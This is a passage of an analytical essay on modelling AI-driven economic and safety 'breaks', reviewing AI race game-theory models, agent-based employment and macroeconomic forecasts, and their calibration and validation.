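A modest change in total progress can also come from a much larger change in one of its inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a doubling in the pace of overall progress and works backwards to the research labour needed to produce it. Growth in computing hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times the labour. After several months of faster progress the easiest ideas have gone, which raises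 the labour needed to about ten times the original amount.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. Such reports may be too high, because an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Still, if the reasoning is right, a break of this kind should affect researchers' daily work well before it changes a capability trend.

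### GATE and its single planner

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes the wider economy, which the AI Futures Model leaves out, and represents it with three linked sets of equations. Investment buys computing and research, computing lets AI automate more tasks, and automation raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. This loop can make economic growth accelerate, but the acceleration is limited by how fast data centres can be built and by tasks that remain hard to automate.

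In *GATE*, one imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise a typical household's consumption over time. Epoch AI chose this design to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. Because the planner has no rivals, the model leaves out competitive pressure to cut safety testing. Users can make the planner uncertain about how much computing power automation requires, or have it ignore some of the wider benefits of research, but the model still has only one planner. Users can also assume either that all displaced workers move smoothly to other tasks or that they all leave the labour force for good.

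*GATE* is therefore a reasonable tool for studying how fast an economy could grow if investment in AI pays off. To find out whether one bank's decision to replace its clerks will lead other banks to do the same, a treasury needs a model that represents each bank separately.

### When totals are enough

Differences between actors don't affect the total when every actor responds in the same proportion. If a tax makes every firm use 5% less AI, total use falls by 5%, however unequal the firms are. Modelling each firm separately would give the same result but add more settings that could be wrong.

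Differences between actors start to matter when people act only past a threshold, when each person watches particular others, when early choices limit later ones, or when there are so few actors that one unusual decision changes the total. A modeller can check whether the differences matter by giving every actor the average characteristics and running the program again. In Granovetter's example, all 100 people would then have a threshold of 49.5, so everyone would wait for someone else to begin and the riot of 100 would not happen.

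An equation that includes the full range of thresholds is often a good compromise. Solving it can locate Granovetter's jump at 12.2 without simulating individuals. Simulation is worth the extra effort mainly when networks, chance or the order of moves affect the result.

### The Lucas critique

Economists have another reason to distrust equations for totals. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that relations between totals tend to fail when a policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. His main example was inflation and unemployment. For years, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Once workers and companies expected the inflation, they raised wages and prices to match, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

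A licensing law for AI could fail in the same way. Suppose companies carry out 20 training runs a year above a certain size, and a government decides to require a licence for each. A forecast based on past runs would be 20 applications a year. But some companies might train models just below the limit and others might move abroad, leaving only five applications. An agent-based model in which companies weigh the cost of a licence against the value of a larger AI model could reveal the problem before the law passed.

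Lucas's objection is an argument for modelling behaviour, which doesn't always require many separate actors. The single planner in *GATE* also changes its investments when conditions change, so the objection only partly applies to *GATE*.

The critique also applies to many agent-based models. A rule such as "halve safety testing when more than six months behind" summarises how companies behaved under past conditions, and a new law or a frightening accident could change that behaviour. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay a training run would have contradicted any rule under which a leading company never slows down alone. A modeller can let the simulated companies learn and switch rules, but must then assume how they learn, which may also change.

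Rules based on things a policy doesn't change, such as the time it takes to build a data centre, should hold for longer than rules based on habit. For rules based on habit, the modeller can run the model with several rival versions. If safety testing collapses under all of them, the warning doesn't depend on knowing exactly how companies think. But if it collapses only when companies ignore the risk of losing their licence, someone needs to find out how much they fear losing it.

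## Rule-based models of AI races, adoption and employment

In one series of AI race models, simulated developers change their behaviour by copying rivals that earn more. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used this rule in *To regulate or not* to work out when developers would abandon safety precautions and when a regulator should stop them. Their method, evolutionary game theory, comes from biology, where researchers use it to study how behaviours spread through animal populations.

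### Safe and unsafe developers

Two developers race towards a goal that is W steps away. A safe developer takes every precaution and completes one step per round. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves s times as fast, but runs a risk p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. The first to finish wins a large prize, B, and developers who tie share it equally.

Developers also earn a little each round from the products they make on the way, and safe ones pay a small cost for their precautions, but these amounts hardly matter when the prize is large enough. Two safe developers finish together after W rounds, so each earns B/2W per round from the prize. An unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds, which multiplies its earnings per round by s, but it keeps them only with probability 1 − p.

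| Earnings per round | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/2W | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p) × sB/W | (1 − p) × sB/2W |

If everyone is safe, each developer earns B/2W. If everyone is unsafe, each earns (1 − p) × sB/2W. Safety is therefore better for the group when 1 > (1 − p) × s, or

p > 1 − 1/s

That doesn't mean safety will spread. Suppose half the developers are safe and half unsafe, so that each meets both kinds equally often. A safe developer then earns B/4W on average, and an unsafe one earns (1 − p) × 3sB/4W. Safe developers earn more, and others copy them, only when 1 > 3 × (1 − p) × s, or

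p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 appears because an unsafe developer can win a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one. That is three times the total for a safe developer, which wins half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%, matching the figures Han and colleagues give. Between these boundaries, developers would all be better off if everyone developed safely, but they end up developing unsafely.

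The paper's own settings show how this happens. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, two safe developers earn 50 each per round. At a disaster risk of 60%, two unsafe developers earn 30 each. But an unsafe developer earns 60 against a safe rival, who gets nothing, so each does better by being unsafe whatever the other does. In a half-and-half population, unsafe developers average 45 and safe ones 25. A developer compares itself with another and copies it with probability

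1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's earnings − own earnings)))

The number β sets how strongly developers respond to a difference in earnings. At the paper's value of 0.1, a safe developer copies an unsafe one 88% of the time, while an unsafe developer copies a safe one 12% of the time.

The upper boundary is a tipping point. At a disaster risk of 80%, safe development spreads as long as unsafe developers are less than 1.67 times as fast as safe ones. If new tools made unsafe developers twice as fast instead of 1.5 times as fast, most developers would eventually become unsafe, even though a disaster would be no less likely. A forecaster who extrapolated from the industry's good safety record would miss the change.

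### What the boundaries depend on

Han and colleagues recommend regulation between the two boundaries. Safety spreads without it above the upper boundary. They argue that regulation would do harm below the lower one, because developers there earn more when they all take risks.

This last conclusion depends on measuring earnings per round, which rewards developers for finishing early. If only the size of the prize mattered, a group of unsafe developers would share B × (1 − p), which is always less than B. Safety would then be better for the group at any level of risk, and the upper boundary would be 67% whatever the speed advantage. An early finish may be very valuable if the prize is a cure for a disease, but it is worth much less if the companies are only competing to serve an existing market.

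The calculation also counts only what developers earn. With s = 1.5 and a 30% chance of disaster, it favours skipping every precaution. Han and colleagues report that the boundaries stay the same when everyone in the race shares the damage, but that still excludes the public. The lower boundary is therefore a poor guide for a government, which has to consider people who would suffer from a disaster but have no chance of winning the prize.

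The speed advantage, s, is probably the easiest of the model's main quantities to estimate. If a careful company lost six weeks a year to safety work (about the minimum length of the delay Anthropic announced in November 2026), a rival that did no safety work would have s = 52/46, or about 1.13, and the boundaries would be 12% and 71%. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the probability of disaster.

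In long races, developers' choices depend on what they earn along the way, because a prize of 10,000 adds only 0.01 per round if the goal is a million steps away. In each round, customers may find out that a developer is unsafe and refuse its product. With the paper's market size and costs and a 60% chance of exposure, developers stay safe even when the disaster risk is below 22%, where they would all earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, though the objection about the public applies here too.

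More competitors make short races worse. The lower boundary doesn't move, but a single unsafe team among five can take the whole prize instead of a fifth of it. Repeating the calculation for N teams, with every mix of safe and unsafe rivals equally likely, gives an upper boundary of

1 − 1 / (s × N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N))

For five teams and s = 1.5, this is 94%. Safety would spread unaided only if skipping precautions almost guaranteed a disaster.

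### Developers on unequal networks

In the original model, any developer can race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead placed about 1,000 simulated developers on networks, where each raced against and copied only its neighbours.

The results barely changed on a square grid, where every developer has four neighbours, but changed a lot on scale-free networks, where most developers have a few connections and a few hubs have very many. In short races, safe behaviour emerged at much lower levels of risk than before, though some developers remained unsafe in the range where regulation was needed. The effect was stronger when a developer's neighbours were also connected to one another.

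The improvement depends on how developers measure success. Cimpeanu and colleagues add up a developer's earnings from all its races. At a disaster risk of 60%, a safe hub with 19 safe neighbours and one unsafe neighbour earns 19 × 50 = 950. If the unsafe neighbour has two races, both against safe rivals, it earns 2 × 60 = 120. It sees that the hub earns more and becomes safe. If developers instead divide their earnings by their number of races, the hub averages 47.5 and the neighbour 60, so the neighbour has no reason to change. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made this adjustment throughout, the benefit of unequal networks almost vanished.

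Either measure could be right for a real company. A start-up may well imitate a giant's safety practices because the giant is successful overall. But the start-up's managers may also realise that the giant is rich because it sells to more markets, and copy whatever is most profitable in their own.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also simulated a regulator concentrating on a few important developers by making the best-connected ones, the hubs, permanently safe. In short races, converting the hubs sharply increased safety among everyone else. In long races, converting only the largest hub, one developer in 1,000, was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even when developers would have earned more by taking risks. Giving the converted developers extra money or speed did not help if there were too few of them. The case for regulating a few leading companies is therefore stronger if others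 copy them because of their size, and a survey of smaller developers could check this.

### People playing the race

Developers in these models change their behaviour after comparing earnings. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do by having 338 participants play a version of the race online in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random. The player who was ahead won 100 points but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback reached its maximum, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, only if a player chose unsafe every time.

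With s = 1.5, the upper boundary in the original model falls between 60% and 90%, so players in the 90% group should have chosen the safe option much more often than those in the 60% group, but the two groups chose unsafe equally often. A separate test of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. Unlike in the original race, moving faster did not end the game sooner, but the result still suggests that people respond less to the level of risk than the model assumes.

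Players responded more to their rivals. When a player was level in the race and had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. Players also tended to choose unsafe more often when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Even then, online volunteers playing for small sums may behave differently from company directors.

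If the patterns are real, they change how a break could begin. Developers who compare earnings abandon safety because unsafe rivals earn more, but when developers copy a rival's last move, one unsafe decision can set off a series of them before anyone has earned anything. The original model included developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move, though including them made no difference to the boundaries in short races. Fernández Domingos and Han added players who start unsafe and then copy in the same way. In the version that fitted their data best, players copied a strategy that earned 50 points more only 62% of the time. This much randomness makes the population more mixed and the tipping point less sharp.

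Other follow-up work adds users and regulators. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to trust an AI system, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to do their job properly. Unless regulators have a reason to spend money on enforcement, trust and safe development both fail. Rewarding good regulators can prevent this if the technology isn't too risky for users. Users can also prevent it by trusting AI only when regulators are effective, as long as enforcement is cheap enough. Regulators can fail in this model, whereas the original race model treats regulation as an outside remedy.

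The work is still at an early stage. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the joint development of AI companies, users and regulators as a direction for future research, and proposes studying it with game theory, experiments and simulations that use language models.

### Countries and companies that plan ahead

Economists usually assume that players work out their best choice instead of copying others. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. They can solve for it with algebra, without simulating a population.

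*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, uses this approach to study two countries. Each chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first gains A, and the other gains a smaller amount, B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one has a chance x, less than half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c because of the extra danger.

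Suppose the rival keeps to the normal pace. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it pays if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left-hand side is 16. If the harm from the danger, c, is less than 16, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is more than 16, the normal pace is also stable, provided that each country trusts the other to keep to it. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same however large c is, because it will suffer that harm either way.

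The race between safe and unsafe developers has the same two forms. With s = 1.5, it is a prisoner's dilemma at disaster risks from 33% to 67%. Above 67%, a developer facing a safe rival does better to stay safe, so an all-safe group and an all-unsafe group are both stable. Equilibrium analysis alone cannot show which will occur, but the copying rule predicts unsafe development at risks up to 78% and safe development above that. This prediction is the main benefit of simulating a population, though it is only as reliable as the copying rule.

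Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with a chance of AGI arriving in each. Restraint is easier to maintain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development earns good returns in the meantime. Han and colleagues' results for long races also show that the time left matters. A forecast that AGI is close could therefore weaken an agreement even if the technology had not changed.

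The models disagree about whether a very high risk would stop a race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. The danger grows as the best AI system gets further ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, but a lasting joint slowdown from a tied position is not. When the danger is intermediate, racing is still an equilibrium, and so is pacing, in which a leader slows or stops to let safety research catch up. When the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

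In RAND's single-round model, by contrast, mutual acceleration is stable however large c becomes, because Abraham and colleagues assume that the full cost is unavoidable once one country accelerates, so the other gains nothing by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger keeps changing, and a company that pauses can rely on its rival's own interest in avoiding a disaster. This seems closer to a race in which companies release increasingly capable AI models. RAND's assumption suits a race in which a single secret project could cross a dangerous threshold before anyone noticed.

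Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to maintain if rivals see a company's new capabilities only after a delay, because the company can build a larger lead before they respond. Abraham and colleagues likewise stress that countries need ways to verify what others are doing.

### More companies, more danger?

Results differ more sharply on the effect of the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more companies, the industry as a whole puts more into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. The five-team version of the copying model gives a similar result.

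Companies race once there are enough of them, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. For example, if winning is worth 50 but AGI brings a 60% chance of a disaster in which every company loses 100, the winner's expected value is 50 − 60 = −10. A company that stays out while others race still expects to lose 60. If joining gives it a one-in-ten chance of winning and doesn't change the chance of disaster, its expected loss falls to 55, so it joins. The University of Chicago's public policy school suggests in its account of the research that this could explain why AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it (UChicago Harris, 2026).

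Extra resources also reduce the risk of catastrophe only when there are fewer companies than the same threshold. Each company can then use more computing power and staff to increase both safety and speed. Above the threshold, extra resources make the race more dangerous. A tax on computing power could therefore make an industry of three companies less safe and an industry of thirty safer (the numbers are only illustrative). Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can benefit from a believable promise to slow down, because its rivals then slow down too.

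Polborn (2025), an earlier model by one of the same economists, has the opposite result about the number of competitors. The danger comes from having at least two, and additional ones make everyone less reckless. The results seem to differ because the players make different choices. In the earlier model, they choose how much of a dangerous activity to undertake. More rivals may make them less reckless because each has a smaller chance of winning and so gives up less by holding back. In the later model, companies divide a budget between speed and safety. The two models have different implications for a regulator deciding whether to block a merger between AI companies. The regulator could begin by finding out whether companies take money from safety when they speed up.

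### Can a population model describe a handful of companies?

Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and outsiders can't see how they make decisions. So a method designed for large populations whose members copy one another looks like a poor fit for modelling them.

Group size does matter. Suppose the disaster risk is 90%, a level at which safety should prevail, and one developer in an otherwise safe group turns unsafe. Under the earnings and copying rule above, if nobody else changes spontaneously, the chance that all the others eventually follow is about 5% in a group of four and practically zero in a group of 100. A simulation of 100 developers would therefore miss the danger that, in a group of four, one chief executive's mistake could start a qualitative break.

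Supporters of the population approach can reply that there is more than one race. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, in which members of the research team explain the original model, describes hundreds of races towards different goals, including AI for digital marketing and for military hardware. The copying rule is much more believable for the thousands of companies in such markets than for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose executives study one another closely and plan several moves ahead. An equilibrium model suits those three companies better, though it assumes a consistency that real executives may lack.

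The lack of data is a more serious problem, and equilibrium models share it.

| Work | What it measured | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Nothing from the AI industry | A few simple strategies, copying of higher earners, and values for speed, risk and prize |
| Cimpeanu and colleagues | Nothing from the AI industry; the networks are artificial | The same, plus who competes with whom and how developers compare earnings |
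| Fernández Domingos and Han | The choices of 338 volunteers | The rules and rewards of the game |
| Abraham and colleagues | Nothing from the AI industry | Two identical countries with the same beliefs, and AGI that one of them is certain to develop |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Nothing from the AI industry | Two profit-seeking companies, steady progress in safety, and danger that depends on the leader |

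Without measured values, these models cannot estimate the probability or date of a break. They can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce one, which helps with imagining breaks. A conclusion deserves more trust when it holds under different decision rules. One side's recklessness encourages the other's when agents copy one another, in RAND's equilibrium, and among the volunteers, but the effect of adding competitors varies between models.

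Anthropic's delayed training run offers a real-world test of copying models against the Chicago model. In a copying model, a company's decision to slow down alone can only be a random change, which others will copy if it benefits the company. The Chicago model predicts that rivals will slow down too if they believe the commitment. Researchers could compare how much computing power rivals devote to training before and after the announcement, although six weeks may be too short to show a clear effect.

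### Workers, occupations and exposure

Employment simulations have much better data because governments have surveyed workers for decades. These models also simulate what happens to displaced workers, which is an assumption in Epoch AI's *GATE*.

In *Occupational mobility and automation* (2021), del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues simulated workers moving between 464 American occupations, which they linked using surveys of people who had changed jobs. Published estimates of how easily each occupation could be automated determined where jobs would disappear and where new ones would open. In the simulation, employers lay off workers and post vacancies, and unemployed people apply for jobs in occupations linked to their own.

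The links between occupations can matter as much as the number of jobs lost. Suppose two occupations each lose 1,000 jobs. Workers from the first can move into occupations with 900 vacancies, while workers from the second can move only into occupations with 300. If nobody else applies, 100 workers from the first and 700 from the second remain unemployed. A trend line for total employment would show no difference between the two losses.

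The model reproduced the Beveridge curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be high when vacancies are few, which gives some reason to trust how it matches workers to jobs. But its automation results are conditional forecasts. They show what would happen if machines took over particular jobs at an assumed pace. The estimates of what machines can do date from before ChatGPT, when researchers expected low-paid work to be the most exposed. The model also keeps the links between occupations fixed, although AI could change them by making new jobs easier to learn or by removing the junior posts through which people enter an occupation.

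The *Iceberg Index* (2025), by Chopra and colleagues, covers many more workers but has a narrower purpose. It represents 151 million American workers as separate agents, with more than 32,000 skills across some 3,000 counties, and compares those skills with what thousands of existing AI tools can do. In computing and technology, where AI use is most visible, the skills that these tools can perform account for 2.2% of total US wages. Including administrative, financial and professional work raises the figure to 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion a year.

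The index measures exposure and does not forecast job losses. If AI can do tasks that make up 20% of the value of an accountant's work, an employer with five accountants might dismiss one, give all five more clients or change nothing. The occupations, wages and locations come from data, but matching a tool to a skill requires a judgement about what the tool can do.

The headline figure also doesn't depend on workers or employers reacting to one another. Researchers could calculate it in a spreadsheet by adding up the wages attached to exposed skills, so the 151 million agents don't make it an agent-based forecast. The agents become useful when researchers simulate how adoption might spread. Those results depend on assumptions about when employers adopt AI, including whether they wait for their competitors. Researchers could test whether exposure predicts changes in employment and wages by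 recording each county's score now and comparing it with those changes several years later.

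## Tests of agent-based models, and agents played by language models

Governments can measure some parameters of an agent-based model, such as how often accountants change jobs, but nobody has measured others, such as how readily an AI company copies a reckless rival. Modellers set the unmeasured parameters by calibration, which means choosing values that make the model's output match known data. They then need to validate the model by checking it against data or events they did not use to build it.

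*Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) explains the usual steps of calibration. Some parameters come straight from records. In a housing model, one such parameter might be a 5% cut in the asking price of a flat that has stayed unsold for two months. For a parameter that nobody has measured, the modeller runs the model with many different values and summarises each run in a few statistics, such as average unemployment. The modeller then keeps the value whose statistics come closest to the real ones, or a range of values with more weight on those that fit well.

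Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona cite a comparison across 41 models that found no search method that was clearly the best overall. They consider the choice of which statistics to fit crucial. For example, a model fitted only to average unemployment could match that average and still miss every recession.

Under one definition, a model is "data-driven" only if it takes at least one characteristic of every agent from data, or follows a real series of measurements over time. The simulation of workers moving between 464 American occupations meets this standard, but the AI race models do not.

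### Two rules with the same first year

A good fit to past data doesn't show that a model's rules are right. Suppose two of 1,000 firms use AI agents, and every month each of the others looks at one firm chosen at random.

Under rule A, a firm that sees AI agents in use adopts them with a probability of 20%. Under rule B, only 300 of the firms would ever adopt them, because the other 700 have customers or regulators who insist on human decisions. The willing firms are keener, and adopt with a probability of two thirds when they see AI agents in use. If x firms have adopted so far, the expected number of new adopters in the next month is

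Rule A: 0.2 × (1000 − x) × x/1000 = 0.2x × (1 − x/1000)

Rule B: 2/3 × (300 − x) × x/1000 = 0.2x × (1 − x/300)

While x is small, both come to about 0.2x.

| Month | Adopters under rule A | Adopters under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 18 | 17 |
| 24 | 140 | 110 |
| 36 | 627 | 262 |
| 48 | 957 | 297 |

After a year, the expected totals differ by about half a firm, while chance alone would change the total by roughly ten firms between runs, so no calibration method could distinguish the rules using the first year's totals. Two years later, AI agents have spread through most of the economy under one rule, while adoption has almost stopped under the other.

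Other data can distinguish the rules much sooner. Under rule B, every adopter comes from the 300 firms without strict customers or regulators, compared with only about 30% of adopters under rule A. If researchers know which firms are in that group, a survey of five new adopters would almost always distinguish the rules, because the chance that all five come from the group under rule A is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%.

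### Sensitive settings and rare collapses

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* an old complaint that agent-based models have enough parameters to match almost any pattern. It is also hard to find out what all the parameters do. Twenty parameters with three values each give 3^20 combinations, about 3.5 billion. Modellers can try only a sample, so they look for the few settings that matter most.

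CovidSim, a simulation of individual people from Imperial College London, informed the British government's response to the pandemic in March 2020. The following year, Wouter Edeling and colleagues identified the 19 of its 940 parameters that affected the results most, and found that uncertainty about these could grow up to threefold in the output. The model also matched the observed data poorly. They concluded that varying the parameters does not capture all the uncertainty, because the model's structure and the assumed government measures are uncertain too.

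Poledna and colleagues ran their model of the Austrian economy 500 times from each starting date and averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance. The forecast errors were almost identical with 400 and 600 runs.

Enough runs to estimate an average may still be too few to reveal a rare break. If the economy collapses in one run out of 1,000, a set of 500 runs has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of containing no collapse. Any collapses in the set can disappear in the average, as the failed riots did in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations.

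### Austria from 2010 to 2019

In the Austrian model, each agent stands for one real person or organisation, including about 8.8 million people and more than half a million businesses in 62 industries. Firms use simple growth forecasts to decide how much to produce, then hire workers, borrow from a bank and look for customers. A bankruptcy can reduce the income of other firms and workers and leave the bank less able to lend, which may cause further bankruptcies.

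Poledna and colleagues set the model to match Austria's economy in each of 39 quarters, let it run for up to three years and compared its forecasts with the actual figures. They did the same with several standard models. The simplest, known as AR(1), predicts the next quarter's growth from the current quarter's:

next growth = a + b × current growth

They also tested a DSGE model, the type many central banks use, in which households and firms plan ahead as well as possible.

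The agent-based model's error in forecasting GDP was within 6% of the AR(1) model's at horizons from one quarter to three years. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the same was true of the DSGE model's GDP forecasts. The agent-based model's GDP error two years ahead was 46% smaller than that of a VAR(1), which predicts several economic series from one another's latest values, but even this difference was not significant. Forecasts from neighbouring quarters cover mostly the same events, so 39 quarters contain fewer than five separate two-year periods.

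A simulation of a whole country thus forecast GDP about as well as an equation with two constants. This was still progress, because Poledna and colleagues know of no earlier agent-based model that could compete with standard models, and theirs also gives forecasts for each industry. But Austria had no crisis on the scale of 2008 in those years, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model would predict a break. Nobody could have made exactly these forecasts at the time, because they relied on revised data and on tables of trade between industries that appear four to five years late.

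*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extended the test to 38 countries, with more systematic calibration and 1,000 runs. For Austria between 2015 and 2018, the new model predicted household consumption well, but every model in the comparison failed to predict investment.

The detailed rules may add little to such forecasts. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) used the same kind of Austrian data but modelled firms very differently, letting them start up, compete and close. Its forecasts were similarly accurate with about one 183,000th as much simulated activity. The paper attributes this accuracy to the table of what each industry buys from the others, which both models share. As with rules A and B, GDP forecasts for quiet years can't show which model of firms is right, although the two models might behave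 very differently in a crisis.

### The financial crisis in hindsight

In *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model*, Hommes and Poledna (2023) applied a version of the model to the euro area, with one agent for every thousand people or businesses. They set it to match the economy at the end of 2006 and simulated the next three years.

In one version, the amount a firm can borrow depends on the market value of its assets and on its net worth. When lenders cut back, firms invest less, which can deepen the downturn and reduce lending further. This version produced a recession at about the right time without any outside shock. When Hommes and Poledna removed the borrowing limits, no crisis occurred. The simulated recession was milder than the real one because exports in the model followed their earlier trend. With actual export figures, the simulation closely matched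 the real recession.

For forecasts starting in 2007 and 2008, the GDP errors of the version with borrowing limits were 59% larger than those of a VAR(1) at one quarter ahead, but 53% smaller at three years ahead. Such a model might help a finance ministry decide how much to keep in reserve, but it would be a poor guide to when the ministry will need it.

Hommes and Poledna (2026), in *Forecasting economic crises*, present a later version as an answer to the failure of standard models in 2008. This was a hindcast, because the modellers chose the model's rules after the crisis, although it used only data from before it. Economists had published theories with borrowing limits years earlier, but the standard models of the time left borrowing limits out. A modeller in 2006 would have had to guess that this mechanism, among many possible dangers, was the one to include. People modelling AI are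 in the same position now, since the mechanism behind the next break may already have been published.

Hindcasts also need a check for false alarms, because a model that produces a crisis from every starting point would have predicted the 2008 crisis too. Hommes and Poledna started their model from 48 quarters between 2005 and 2016. Its average GDP errors two and three years ahead were about half those of the VAR(1), which would be unlikely if it had constantly predicted crises that never came. Counting its correct and false crisis predictions would be a more direct test.

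### Britain's lockdown of 2020

Britain's first pandemic lockdown allowed a better test, because the modellers published their forecast before anyone knew the result. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) describes their simulation. Its first results, released on 21 May 2020, predicted that second-quarter GDP would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The Office for National Statistics later estimated the fall at 22.1%. In May 2020, the median forecast of other institutions was a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England's was 30%.

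The simulation covers 55 industries and moves forward one day at a time. Each day, industries hire or dismiss workers, order supplies from one another, produce what they can and share it out among their customers. An industry's output is the smallest of three amounts:

- what its customers have ordered
- what its available workers can produce
- what its stocks of critical supplies allow

It matters which inputs count as critical. Steel companies buy restaurant meals, presumably for canteens and clients, so in a model where every input is essential, closing restaurants would sharply reduce steel production. Many standard models make the opposite mistake and let a steel company replace iron with something else. To avoid both mistakes, Pichler and colleagues used a survey in which industry analysts judged whether each industry could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs.

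Afterwards, the team examined how much of its success was luck by combining six versions of the initial shock with five rules for production. Severe shocks with rigid production made the economy collapse almost completely, and mild shocks with flexible production gave no deep recession. Several combinations in between fitted well, so the accurate total does not show which combination was right. The original forecast was less accurate for individual industries, with an average error of about 14 percentage points. Even the version the team preferred in hindsight gave poor forecasts for car manufacturing and air transport.

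This is only partly an agent-based model. The industries follow simple rules and affect one another, but each has a single representative firm, and one household represents all consumers. The model therefore cannot show one restaurant surviving while its neighbour closes. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona nevertheless count the team's related work among the successes of data-driven agent-based modelling.

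The lockdown was a real break, and extrapolating GDP from 2019 would have missed it. But the simulation calculated how a known shock would spread, and did not predict the pandemic or the government's response. By May, the modellers knew that the lockdown had begun and had estimates of which industries would close and which jobs people could do from home. They also had estimates of how consumers would react, from a 2006 US Congressional Budget Office study of a possible pandemic.

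Analysts could prepare for some AI shocks in the same way. In June 2026 Anthropic's two most advanced models were off the market for almost three weeks. Analysts could survey each industry on whether its work could continue for a month without a particular company's models, then simulate how delays would spread from one industry to the next. They would not need to predict when a government might order such a withdrawal. They would have much less to ask about a change of mechanism, such as AI taking over AI research, because nobody has seen that shock yet.

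### Firms played by a language model

In all of these models, somebody has to write down how the agents decide. A newer approach has a language model decide for them. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* to study whether insurance against AI failures would persuade more companies to adopt AI. Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, makes the decisions for 300 simulated firms in 11 sectors.

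When a firm has to decide, the program describes the firm's situation in text, including its finances, contracts, recent losses and what neighbouring firms are doing. The text also presents up to three of the four companies that sell AI. The language model replies in a fixed format with a choice, such as using AI without insurance. The program checks that the firm's contracts allow the choice and then carries it out.

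The language model keeps no record of earlier decisions, so the program stores each firm's experience as numbers and adds them to the model's prompt. A loss keeps 88% of its weight each round, so after ten rounds, which represent a month, it has 28% of its original weight (0.88^10). Other simulations store past events as sentences and select the most relevant ones for each decision.

The losses come from a separate test in which an AI agent carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as tidying files and drafting emails. The program turns the agent's mistakes into costs for the firms. Yuan and colleagues ran the simulation three times with insurance and three times without, using the same random starting values for each pair of runs.

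| Average after 300 days | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 84% |
| Bankrupt firms | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Total capital (100 at the start) | 101.9 | 103.9 |

Insurance mainly made firms adopt AI sooner. The share of firms using AI averaged 26 to 30 percentage points higher with insurance over the whole period, but was only nine points higher by the end. Three pairs of runs could also easily miss a break. If the market collapsed in one run out of ten, three runs would contain no collapse 73% of the time.

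### What the insurance study validated

Yuan and colleagues report many checks, but some confirm only that the program followed its instructions. One found that firms always saw three of the four AI suppliers, but the program never shows more than three. Another found that firms renewed contracts only when the old ones expired, which is the only time the program allows renewal.

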